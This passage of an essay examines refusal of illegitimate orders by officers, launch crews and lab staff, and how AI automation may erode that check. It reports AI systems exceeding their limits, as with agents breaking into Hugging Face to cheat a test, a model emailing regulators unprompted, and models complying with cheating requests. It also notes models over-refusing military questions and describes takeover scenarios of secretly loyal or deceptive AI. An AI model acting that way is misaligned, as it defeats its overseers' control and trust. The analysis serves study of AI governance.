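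Senior officers have more freedom because they can usually retire. Admiral Alvin Holsey, who commanded US forces in Latin America during the boat strikes, announced in October 2025 that he would retire, less than a year into a job that normally lasts three. News reports linked his decision to disagreements with Hegseth over the strikes. He did not say so in public, and the strikes continued.

### The "illegal orders" video

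On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or the intelligence agencies released a 90-second video addressed to current service members and intelligence officers. "Our laws are clear," said Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain. "You can refuse illegal orders." Two days later Trump called the video "SEDITIOUS BEHAVIOR, punishable by DEATH!"

The six stated the law correctly but did not identify any illegal order. Haley Fuller objected on Military.com that their vague message oversimplified a decision troops make at their own risk. The objection is fair, because a soldier who relied on the video to refuse a deployment could have gone to prison.

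Hegseth could seek to punish Kelly through the military because retired officers who draw a pension remain subject to the military code. The Pentagon announced a review and said it might recall him to active duty for a court-martial. On 5 January 2026 Hegseth formally censured him for having "characterized lawful military operations as illegal" and for advising troops to refuse orders. He also told the Navy to consider lowering Kelly's retired rank, which would cut his pension, and warned Kelly that he might be prosecuted if he continued.

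Kelly sued a week later. In February prosecutors asked a grand jury to indict all six lawmakers, but reportedly failed to convince a single juror. Two days later, in *Kelly v. Hegseth* (2026), Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia temporarily barred the Pentagon from punishing Kelly. He found that the government had probably retaliated against speech that the First Amendment protects.

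Leon did not give serving troops the same freedom. In 1974 the Supreme Court reasoned that the military depends on obedience and upheld the court-martial of an Army captain who had urged soldiers at his base to refuse to fight in Vietnam. Leon noted that no court had extended this reasoning to retired officers, and thought it even less suitable for a senator whose job includes overseeing the military. An officer who urges her own unit to refuse a doubtful order therefore still risks prosecution, even though a senator may remind troops throughout the military of their duty to disobey.

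The government appealed, and Hegseth wrote that "sedition is sedition", according to OPB's *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly’s punishment* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* (2026) reported that at the 7 May hearing, two of the three judges seemed likely to side with Kelly. The appeals court has apparently not yet ruled.

In November 2026 Trump asked on social media whether the six would ever be prosecuted (The Dispute Index, *Trump's 'Seditious Six' prosecution post and the lawmakers' replies*, 2026). Senator Elissa Slotkin, another of the six, wrote in *It's been 1-year since we made a 90-second video* (2026) that they stood by the video. Less prominent people may be easier to silence. Forty-one former military leaders told Leon that many veterans were already staying out of public debate because they feared official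 reprisals.

### Six hours of martial law in South Korea

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television at about 10:30 pm on 3 December 2024. A decree banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's, where the opposition had a majority. Prosecutors later counted about 1,600 soldiers and 3,000 police officers in the operation. Under the constitution, the president must end martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demands it, so Yoon needed to keep lawmakers from voting.

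The officers he relied on responded very differently, according to their testimony and that of their colleagues.

| Officer | Order | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Park An-su, army chief of staff | Take command of martial law | Issued the decree in his own name |
| Yeo In-hyung, head of military counterintelligence | Detain leading politicians | Sent officers and asked the police for help |
| Kwak Jong-keun, head of special forces | Send troops to the Assembly, then drag out lawmakers | Sent the troops, but says he did not carry out the second order |
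| Kim Moon-sang, a colonel in the command that defends Seoul | Let special forces helicopters enter the city's airspace | Withheld permission for about 40 minutes because nobody would explain the flight |
| Cho Sung-hyun, a colonel in the same command | Enter the Assembly and bring out lawmakers | Questioned the order and told reinforcements not to cross the bridge leading to the Assembly |

Many of these responses were mixed. One of Kwak's brigade commanders testified that Kwak had passed on the order to drag lawmakers out, and a battalion commander, Kim Hyung-ki, testified that he had received it but not acted on it. Counterintelligence officers on their way to copy the election commission's servers stalled after military lawyers advised against it, but soldiers from another unit were already inside the commission. Few officers openly defied Yoon. Most who resisted asked questions, waited,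 or did the minimum, which was less dangerous than refusing outright.

The delays mattered because the Assembly had to vote before the troops reached the chamber. Lawmakers climbed fences to get past the police, while crowds obstructed soldiers outside and staff barricaded the doors with furniture. Television and livestreams showed this to the country. At about 1 am, 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law. The helicopters had landed a little over an hour earlier. If Colonel Kim had not delayed them by 40 minutes, the soldiers might have reached the chamber before enough members had arrived to vote. Yoon gave in about three and a half hours after the vote.

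Forethought thinks the commanders who refused orders probably prevented a greater catastrophe. They may well have, but they had help. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance as well as to soldiers and police carrying out their duties half-heartedly. Yoon denied ordering anyone to drag lawmakers out, but the court believed Kwak's account that he had.

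In February 2026 a Seoul trial court found that Yoon had sent troops to paralyse the Assembly. It sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection, and his defence minister to 30 years. Prosecutors also charged Kwak, because he had sent his men to the Assembly before he balked. Yoon's successor decorated Colonel Cho. Korean officers also had an older precedent to consider. After the country became a democracy, courts convicted the generals behind the 1979 coup and the 1980 massacre in Gwangju.

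### Why officers try to guess who will win

The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers in a coup face a coordination problem. Most want to avoid a civil war and end up on the winning side, so each tries to predict what the others will do. Singh interviewed participants in ten coup attempts in Ghana and collected data on attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000. He found that plotters succeed mainly by convincing other officers that the coup has already succeeded, which is why plotters seize broadcasting stations early. Coups led by the most senior officers succeeded most often, partly because they can use the ordinary chain of command to shape what everyone else expects.

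Suppose an officer expects ten years in prison if he backs the losing side in a coup and no punishment if he backs the winner. If he thinks the coup has a 60 percent chance of success, he can expect an average of six years in prison for opposing it and four for joining it, so he joins. If a broadcast persuades him that the chance is only 40 percent, the averages are reversed and he opposes the coup, even though his opinion of the plotters has not changed.

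Unlike in Granovetter's model, the officer doesn't need to see anyone act, because a credible announcement that others are about to act may be enough. This reliance on expectations also explains why a president has a great advantage when he attempts a coup against his own legislature. His soldiers assume that everybody will obey unless somebody gives them a reason to think otherwise. A commander of AI-controlled forces would not need to persuade soldiers that he was winning.

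Singh's theory doesn't fully explain what happened in Seoul. Kim Hyung-ki testified that he was loyal to his organisation, not to individuals, which suggests he cared about more than joining the winning side. But the theory helps explain why the fence-climbing and the livestreams mattered, since they showed wavering officers that the Assembly was still functioning and might win.

### When has refusal worked?

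Soldiers have refused orders most effectively when another authority gave them an order they could obey instead. In February 1981, Spanish officers seized parliament and hoped that regional commanders would join them. King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and ordered the armed forces to defend the constitution, and the coup collapsed. In Moscow in August 1991, the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, was publicly defying the coup's leaders. In both cases, soldiers could disobey the plotters and remain loyal to the state.

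General Xu Qinxian had no such alternative in Beijing in May 1989. He refused to lead his army against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but the Communist Party's leaders had united behind martial law and controlled the news. They replaced him, other officers led his troops into the city, and he spent five years in prison. Few people outside the army knew about his refusal at the time, so it could not change what other commanders expected.

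The American lawmakers' video offered troops moral support, but six members of Congress cannot cancel an order. Korea's constitution let the Assembly do so by vote. Congress would usually have to pass a law over the president's veto, which requires two thirds of both chambers and would probably take more than one night. A federal judge can act within hours if someone brings a case, so a court is the likelier source of a competing order in the United States, though a nuclear launch order would leave only minutes.

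Whether soldiers can see that an order is illegal matters as much as whether there is a rival authority. Soldiers in Seoul could see that they were breaking into a parliament. Suppose an officer tells an Air Force analyst to have an AI model rank protest organisers by influence, and says the list will help keep troops safe. The same list could help protect a convoy or help arrest the president's opponents, and she may never learn which. No crowd is watching her, and she hears from no authority except her commander. She would have trouble showing that the order was manifestly unlawful, so she would probably do better to ask for it in writing and take it to an inspector general than to refuse on the spot.

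## Can anyone in a nuclear chain of command stop a launch?

The crew of an American nuclear missile has little more than a minute to act on a launch order, so it has no time to seek advice, as an analyst given a doubtful order could. The Air Force has also arranged the controls so that one crew's refusal would not stop the launch.

### From the president to the crews

Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this "sole authority" to a 1948 policy paper and attributes it largely to tradition. Sole authority began as a restraint on the military. In August 1945, after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman told his generals not to drop a third bomb without his express permission, as the historian Alex Wellerstein recounted in Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017).

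Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a Princeton researcher, described today's launch procedure in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018).

1. The president talks to advisers, including the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. He can ignore their advice, or decide before they have joined the call.
2. An officer in the Pentagon's war room challenges the president to prove his identity, and he answers with a code from a card.
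3. The war room sends an order, shorter than a tweet, directly to the crews. It specifies the war plan and the starting time, and includes codes that unlock the weapons.
4. The crews compare another code in the order with one in their safe. If the two match, they launch.

Missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's decision, and submarines could fire after about 15 minutes. Bombers would need about eight hours to get near their targets, which leaves more time to reconsider.

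The president does not need the defence secretary's agreement to order a launch. William Perry, who was defence secretary in the 1990s, told Radiolab that he could have advised the president against a launch but not prevented one. *The President and the Bomb, Part III* (Wellerstein, 2017) cites an Air Force manual that likewise does not require the secretary's agreement. Under the manual, the order passes from the president to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and then to the forces.

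### An authentic order may still be unlawful

The codes only prove that an order came through the right channel. To judge whether it was lawful, a crew would need to know what the missiles would hit, how many civilians they would kill, and whether the United States was defending itself. Missile trainees learned in 1970 that they would not know their targets, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Vandermolen v. Stetson* (1977). A soldier must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, but a launch crew sees almost nothing that could make an order's illegality obvious.

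Military lawyers have approved the war plans in advance, so an order to carry one out looks lawful. Blair doubts that they applied the law strictly, since the plans include hundreds of targets inside cities.

The two-person rule doesn't solve this problem. It bars anyone except the president from having sole access to or control over nuclear weapons. Two officers must turn their keys together, so one who is deranged or working for an enemy cannot launch alone. But if the president gives an unlawful order, both officers receive the same authentic message, and neither knows more than the other about why he sent it.

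### How many crews must refuse?

Five two-officer crews, each in its own underground bunker, control a squadron of 50 missiles. Each crew "votes" for a launch by turning its keys, and two votes are enough, according to Business Insider's *Here's how easy it is for the US president to launch a nuclear weapon*. Wiese confirms the two-vote requirement in *The myth of the big red button*, an article for the Air Force. The National Park Service records that Blair was responsible for ten missiles and was a backup for 40 more, which matches the squadron's total of 50.

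The minimum workforce is therefore two crews out of five (m = 0.4), and the blocking condition requires more than 60 percent of the crews to refuse. If three crews refuse, which is exactly 60 percent, the remaining two could still launch, so at least four must refuse to block it.

A crew can vote to launch only if both its officers turn their keys, so four officers could block the launch if each belonged to a different crew, but six could not if they made up three whole crews. If each crew independently had a 50 percent chance of refusing, at least four crews would refuse only 19 percent of the time, and the missiles would launch the other 81 percent.

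Even four refusals may not prevent a launch. According to the National Park Service, the second vote can come from an airborne command centre, so one willing crew might be enough. An Air Force officer told Wiese that an aircraft could launch the missiles even if every crew underground were compromised. A crew can try to inhibit a launch that others have started, but several other crews can override it, so one crew can't reliably delay a launch.

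Refusal also has almost no time to spread. The commander of one missile crew told PBS that she talked to the other crews constantly, so they are not as isolated as workers in a compartmentalised project. But an officer who would refuse only after a colleague did would have about a minute to hear of the first refusal and change her mind. At least 36 of the 45 crews in the Air Force's nine missile squadrons would have to refuse to keep every land-based missile in its silo, and the submarines and bombers would still be available.

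### Officers who asked questions

The Air Force tries to remove likely refusers before they reach a bunker. According to Wiese, its screening programme excludes both people who might launch without an order and those "less likely to turn keys when ordered".

In 1970, the Air Force sent John VanderMolen, an intelligence officer, to missile training. An instructor invited anyone with qualms about nuclear weapons to speak up early. VanderMolen did, and a colonel assured him that leaving the course would not harm his career except to keep him away from nuclear weapons. The Air Force then withheld his promotion and, in February 1971, discharged him for expressing doubt that he could carry out a launch order. The D.C. Circuit overturned the discharge six years later because the Air Force had broken its own rules, including one that required it to tell him he could have a lawyer. The court did not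 decide whether the Constitution protected him.

In 1973, Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training as a launch officer while President Richard Nixon was under great strain from the Watergate scandal. After class, Hering asked how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president", as quoted in Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?* His instructor told him to put the question in writing. The Air Force took him off the course about six days before graduation.

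Hering had learned about elaborate checks on the crews and assumed that similar checks existed at the top. The Air Force replied that he had no need to know, according to Slate (2011). He lost his promotion, his flight pay and his top secret clearance, and the Air Force forced him to retire after he exhausted his appeals. He became a long-distance truck driver.

Hering and the head of Strategic Air Command disagreed about whether Hering would have obeyed a launch order. The commander wrote that Hering always attached a condition when he promised to turn his key, such as believing that the order was legal. Hering told Radiolab that this was false. His letter said that he would turn the key, but with "a conflict of conscience". If Hering's account is right, he lost his career for wanting to know about a safeguard, even though he never refused an order.

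Screening of this kind hinders collective refusal much more than punishing people afterward does. It removes the people who would refuse even if no one else did, those with a threshold of zero in Granovetter's terms, and everyone else in the class learns not to mention their doubts.

### What have senior officials tried?

In the summer of 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger was reportedly so worried about Nixon that he told the military to check any unusual order from the White House with him before carrying it out. Blair writes that Secretary of State Henry Kissinger was also involved. The story comes largely from Schlesinger's own later accounts, and no written copy of the instruction is known, so it is unclear who received it or whether the officers in the war room would have followed it. Schlesinger had no legal power to veto a launch, and Blair calls such back channels unreliable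 and a bad precedent.

Two generals described refusal as an official safeguard in November 2017, when Donald Trump was threatening North Korea. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told senators that the military would not follow an illegal nuclear order. He said he would tell the president that he was not ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would happen then, Kehler answered, "I don't know exactly." John Hyten, who led the command at the time, said a few days later that if an order was illegal, he would tell the president so and they would work out a legal option.

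Blair was not convinced. The war room would normally send the order to Strategic Command and the crews at the same time, so a general who objected would have to send a cancellation, which would almost certainly arrive too late. Neither general explained what would make an order illegal, and neither claimed a right to refuse one that was lawful but disastrous.

Their assurances are more believable when a president has to prepare for a strike. The political scientist Peter Feaver told PBS that the president can decide alone but needs many people to carry out his decision, and that a debate over a preventive war would give them plenty of opportunity to change his mind. According to Inkstick, the officer who transmits the order works in a team of about two dozen people. Wellerstein expects that the military would somehow avoid an obviously deranged order. He worries more about a rash order that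 looks normal, and points out that hoping the system will break down at a convenient moment is not a check.

General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, intervened before any launch order was given. He called his Chinese counterpart on 30 October 2020 and again on 8 January 2021, two days after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol, to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. The journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported in their book *Peril* that on 8 January Milley also told senior officers in the war room to involve him if they received a launch order.

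Critics accused Milley of seizing a power that belonged to the president. He told the Senate that the defence secretary's staff had coordinated his calls to China, and that he was not qualified to judge the president's mental health. The Congressional Research Service cites a memo in which he told Congress that he was in the chain of communication for a launch but not in the chain of command. By his account, he had only reminded officers of the normal procedure. The reminder might have allowed a few minutes for argument, but it gave him no power to stop a launch. In January 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth suspended Milley's security clearance and withdrew his bodyguards.

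### Arkhipov and Petrov

Two Soviet officers are famous for preventing a nuclear war, but neither refused a launch order from his country's leader. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force the submarine B-59 to the surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, did not know whether war had begun and reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. In the popular version, three officers had to agree to fire, and only Vasili Arkhipov refused.

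The evidence that Arkhipov alone vetoed the launch is weak. The story depends heavily on what Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled decades later. Even in his account, Savitsky calmed down after talking to both Arkhipov and the political officer, then decided to surface. Other Soviet submariners doubted that Savitsky had seriously intended to fire. Arkhipov may well have helped to calm him. He was unusually well placed to do so because, as chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, he could speak to the captain as an equal.

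On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when satellites appeared to detect five American missiles. He reasoned that a real attack would involve many more, and he distrusted the new system, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had in fact registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust.

Petrov's superiors might not have launched even if he had passed on the warning. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that nobody could have decided on a nuclear strike from a single source, because commanders also needed confirmation from ground radar and other systems. Russia had an interest in making its system look safe, but the radars would have shown no missiles. Petrov's judgement still spared his leaders a false alarm at a very tense time. He could exercise it because his job was to assess evidence,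 unlike an American launch crew, whose job is to carry out a decision.

### Why make obedience reliable?

Sonya McMullen, a former missile officer, gave Radiolab the standard defence of the system. Nuclear weapons deter an attack only if the enemy believes the United States would strike back. If crews might debate the order, an enemy might gamble that they would not fire. Obedience also keeps the decision with an elected civilian, as Truman wanted.

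This argument is strongest for retaliation. An enemy would gain little confidence from learning that American crews might refuse to start an unprovoked war. However, the United States has long allowed for using nuclear weapons first to defend its allies, and doubts about obedience could weaken that threat. Crews receive the same kind of message for retaliation and for a first strike, so they cannot tell which one they are carrying out, and any discretion over one would extend to the other. A second person who has the same information as the president could treat the two differently.

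### Would a second approver help?

Most reformers would therefore add a check near the president. In 2017, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that the defence secretary confirm that a first-use order really came from the president, and that the attorney general certify that it was legal. Blair considered this one of the strongest proposals, as long as lawyers settled the criteria in advance. The proposal's weakness is that the president chooses both officials and can dismiss them.

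The Union of Concerned Scientists (2020) suggested that the war room send a launch order only if two officials in the presidential line of succession confirmed it. The government already tracks these officials' whereabouts for emergencies. The physicist Lisbeth Gronlund (2025) urged Trump to require two further approvals for any use of nuclear weapons, and to discuss requiring a vote of Congress for first use. A bill by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and specifically authorised the strike.

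Opponents object that a check takes time. Blair wrote that a president who receives warning of an attack may have six minutes or less to decide, and that Congress might act too slowly even if an enemy strike were only imminent. However, the submarines would survive a first wave, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that no rule requires a president to launch on warning. Some other nuclear states already involve more people in the decision, and many give an important role to a civilian defence chief or the head of the general staff, according to War on the Rocks.

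None of these proposals appears to have become law or policy. Markey and Lieu have introduced their bill repeatedly without success, and the president still had sole authority as of a September 2025 review by the Federation of American Scientists. Lawyers disagree about whether Congress may dictate the chain of command inside the executive branch. Blair suggested that Congress could instead withhold money for new weapons until the Pentagon devised its own check.

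### Choosing how much refusal it takes

The designers of any system that needs several approvals also set, deliberately or not, how many refusals will stop it. Suppose each of five crews has a 10 percent chance of failing to act, because it refuses or because an enemy has destroyed it. The table leaves out the aircraft and shows what happens as the number of votes needed for a launch rises.

| Votes needed | Crews that must refuse to block a launch | Chance that an order succeeds |
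|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 99.999% |
| 2 | 4 | 99.95% |
| 3 | 3 | 99.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 91.9% |
| 5 | 1 | 59.0% |

Requiring two votes instead of one greatly reduces the risk from rogue crews and barely reduces reliability. If each crew had a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to launch without an order, the risk of an unauthorised launch would fall from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 100,000. Requiring all five votes would let any crew stop an unlawful order, but it would also let an enemy disable the squadron by destroying one bunker.

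An AI lab faces the same choice when it decides who can release a copy of its most powerful model. If any two of five custodians can approve a copy, a lone thief will fail, but a chief executive who wants a secret copy needs only two compliant people. If all five must approve, one refusal is enough to stop the release. That rule is much more practical for a lab than for a missile force, because a lab rarely has to copy a model within minutes. The rule works only if the chief executive cannot replace a custodian who refuses.

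## What happens to staff leverage when AI does the work?

If AI can do what the staff do, leaders no longer need the staff's consent. A lab or agency that automates its work may come to need as few willing people as a missile squadron, which can launch its missiles with two willing crews. The Air Force chose that number, whereas a lab or agency may get there without anyone deciding how many people should be needed.

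### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made this four-step argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025). They were writing about AI far more capable than any that existed then. It would surpass top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and control robots that could replace soldiers.

1. Leaders need other people in order to use power. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers.
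2. Advanced AI could do those people's jobs.
3. Whoever controls the AI could make it loyal to one person or a small group, whereas a leader has to earn and keep the loyalty of people.
4. The leader could then do things that human staff would have refused to do or exposed.

Gene Sharp treated rulers' dependence on others as a permanent weakness, but the three researchers think AI could remove it.

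In one hypothetical lab, managers replace senior engineers with an AI that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits too, but managers leave these out, arguing that they would reduce productivity. The AI will therefore obey a chief executive who tells it to make the next model secretly loyal to him, provided no law forbids this. Each model can pass this loyalty to the next, until one of them runs military equipment.

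In one scenario for the civil service, a popular president demands AI that puts his directives first and makes only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but he replaces the staff with AI anyway and the courts let him. Resigning no longer gives officials leverage, because every resignation vacates a post he wanted to automate. Cheap AI labour would also let him use legal powers that governments have always lacked the staff to use fully, for instance by investigating every minor offence his opponents commit.

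Officials might rush to buy robot soldiers for the army because of tension with a rival power. If the developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first, the robots might sometimes carry out illegal orders. A plotter would not need to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep other forces from intervening.

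### How well does the argument hold up?

OpenAI's directors learned in 2023 how much a lab can depend on its staff. But staff often comply with orders they dislike, as did the Justice Department lawyer who signed the request to drop the Adams case. Replacing people who would have obeyed anyway with AI removes little protection. Replacing staff probably removes more protection than the record of open refusals suggests, though, because leaders avoid giving orders they expect their staff to refuse or leak.

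The claim about loyalty depends on how much research a lab has automated. Forethought concedes that it would currently be very hard to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing, because the training takes a lot of technical work. The danger grows once AI does that work. Making a model openly loyal is easier, because a president can point out that he commands the armed forces and a chief executive can say that an obedient system is more productive.

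Nobody can yet be sure that an AI would stay loyal to its owner. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test that OpenAI had given them. Forethought thinks this unreliability is little reassurance, because a deceptive AI might help a plotter seize power and then take it for itself.

A leader with a loyal AI workforce would still have to deal with courts, rival labs and other countries, so replacing staff who could refuse would not be enough for him to take over a country. But strikes and civil disobedience, which citizens would turn to if the courts failed, would also weaken if AI could keep the economy running.

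### A falling minimum workforce

The blocking condition shows how automation changes the number of people who must refuse. Suppose 100 people work on a project, and they are so unusually principled that each independently has a 90 percent chance of refusing to help with a misuse.

| People the project needs | People who must refuse to block it | Chance that enough refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 41 | Almost 100% |
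| 25 | 76 | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 91 | 45% |
| 2 | 99 | 0.03% |
| 0 | No number is enough | 0% |

Automating enough work to cut the minimum staff from 60 people to 25 barely affects the staff's ability to block the project, but cutting it from 25 to 2 eliminates that ability. Staff leverage may therefore look intact until shortly before it disappears. These exact chances would not apply to real colleagues, who influence one another, but in any workforce where a few people are willing to do the work, the others can't block the project once it needs only those few.

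AI can also replace staff who walk out, as new hires can, but without the delay of recruiting. If a project needs 60 percent of its staff to keep running, and AI can immediately do the work of that 60 percent, the project can continue even if everyone leaves.

Layoffs can increase the leverage of the staff who remain. If the lab dismisses 98 people and keeps the two it needs, either of them can stop the work by refusing to do it, at least until the lab replaces her. But the chief executive decides which two to keep, and can choose people who seem unlikely to refuse.

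### How much lab research has AI taken over?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, is one of the most detailed accounts of automation inside a lab. In October, agents working without human help completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents, so the figures do not isolate improvements in the agents.

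Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI says that "humans are still central to AI development", as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40 percent of the team's headcount, or 30 percent of its computing power. If that is right, six people with agents are worth about as much to a team as ten people without them. The question was hypothetical, and researchers may answer differently once they have to do their missing colleagues' work. But a manager facing a walkout would want to know something similar.

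Other figures suggest a similar shift:

- In mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* report (2026). Before June the agents had worked fewer hours in total than the people.
- OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled roughly every month, according to Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.
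- By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.
- Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

None of these figures measures the smallest workforce a lab needs. A lab whose AI writes 80 percent of the code cannot dismiss 80 percent of its engineers if the remaining work still needs most of them. In the six months to the September report, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. Researchers also seldom used agents for high-level planning.

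The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck even if AI can do every task that someone can clearly specify, because the work between those tasks is essential but hard to formalise. He points out that many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code and still need their engineers. He also noted that Anthropic's own chart put the highest level of automation at zero. His prediction is about whole jobs and organisations, where it may well hold for some time.

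A particular misuse may need far fewer people than running a lab does. Without AI agents, a chief executive could not retrain a model alone to remove a safeguard that protects journalists' sources. If an agent can prepare the data, start the training and fix whatever breaks, he may need only access to the computers. One person could then be enough for that job, even while the lab still depends on thousands of employees.

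Automation may also make it harder for staff to find out what their colleagues are doing, because they help each other less. An engineer helping a colleague fix a training run might ask what it is for. An Anthropic employee regretted that each small favour Claude does for someone is "a lost bid for human collaboration". At OpenAI, researchers now take fewer technical problems to other teams, and one team has stopped holding help sessions.

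### Why a few experts may gain leverage first

When agents do most of the routine work, the people who direct them become more valuable. Suppose an expert's team used to run ten experiments a month and now runs 100 with agents. If her refusal halts the team for a month, the lab loses 100 experiments instead of ten. A junior colleague who used to run one of the ten has lost nearly all his leverage, because an agent can run it instead.

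Hiring at Anthropic fits this pattern. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior positions make up a smaller share of its technical hiring than before, and that hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgement. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical staff half the working week. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, explained the preference for experienced people by saying "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*.

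Researchers' advantage over AI in choosing what to do next may not last. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had led a session in an unhelpful direction and asked its models what they would have done next. Another model, which could see how the session turned out, judged the answers. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time. In 127 cases where the researcher had made a strong choice, however, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

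The experts with the most leverage also have reasons not to use it. Many of them hold valuable shares and work closely with the chief executive, like La Boétie's favourites. Those who supervise others lack the legal protection for joint action that their junior colleagues have. Senior researchers need that protection less, however, because the lab would lose a lot by dismissing them.

A lab employee could use her temporary leverage to get rules that will outlast it. Forethought recommends that labs keep different human teams in charge of different stages of development, even after AI can do all of it, and have several people review the code that goes into a model. Both rules would deliberately keep high the number of people a lab needs. They would also slow the lab down, so its leaders are more likely to accept them while they still need the employees asking for them.

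### An AI that refuses

If AI takes over employees' work, it might also take over their role in refusing illegitimate orders. Anthropic's constitution, published in its current form in January 2026, adopts this idea in setting out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave. It says that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed "many hands", and asks Claude to think of itself as one of them. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells Claude to refuse to help with such seizures even if Anthropic asks. It also lists helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society among the few things Claude must never do, whatever the instructions or arguments.

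The constitution gives Claude fewer options than a human employee has. Claude may object and decline, but not lie, sabotage the work or resist retraining. For now, Anthropic also wants Claude to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, even as a last resort, because it does not yet trust Claude's judgement on this. In a 2025 test, Anthropic told an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, to act boldly in a simulated drug company, and the model emailed regulators about falsified trial data. Forethought proposes that AI systems alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. A lab could authorise these alerts in advance.

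The constitution asks Claude to judge whether power is legitimate, for instance by whether someone gained it through a fair process and remains accountable. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, relies on the law instead. It proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all government, serve their principals only within the law and refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Lawmakers would place legal duties directly on the agents. The paper argues that this has become practical because current models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts, so nobody has to translate statutes into code.

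A legal standard has the advantage that legislatures wrote it, but Forethought points out that some steps towards a coup may be legal, including giving a model a secret loyalty, so lawmakers or labs would have to prohibit them separately. Which laws an agent should follow and how sure it should be that an order breaks one are also open questions, according to Forethought's later post on government AI. A model that used the soldier's standard, refusing only manifestly unlawful orders, would refuse to carry out a massacre but might comply with an order to rank protest leaders by influence.

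### What does the Pentagon want, and what do current models do?

In January 2026, by contrast, Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". During the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, complained that the company had built its own policy preferences into Claude through the constitution. Anthropic had already partly accommodated such customers. In 2025 it announced that its models for national security agencies would refuse less often when handling classified material, and it says that some specialised models do not fully fit the constitution.

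The military has a legitimate complaint when AI models refuse its questions, because a medic under fire who asks about blast injuries needs an answer. In 2026, researchers at EdgeRunner AI, which builds models for soldiers, tested public models on military questions written by Army veterans, and some of the models refused nearly all of them. The researchers also removed most of one model's refusals by editing its weights, with only a small loss of skill at other military tasks. But removing refusals this way to help the medic may also remove the model's refusal to help with a crime.

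There is little public evidence on whether current models would refuse to help with a power grab. The closest well-known experiment concerns petty cheating. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Nils Köbis and colleagues had people delegate the reporting of die rolls to other people or to AI models, with higher reported numbers earning more money. When told to cheat as much as possible, most of the models usually complied, while the human agents usually declined even though complying would have earned them more. An explicit ban on cheating, placed with the request, reduced the models' compliance more than general appeals to ethics did.

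Those models are now old, and a model that fudges a die roll might still refuse to help overthrow a government. But someone plotting a coup would seldom ask for all the help in one request. Forethought notes that some of the work looks like lobbying or ordinary security research, and that the pattern may appear only across many sessions. Like an engineer on a compartmentalised project, an AI that sees one harmless piece at a time would have trouble recognising what the work is for.

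### Objections to relying on AI's refusal

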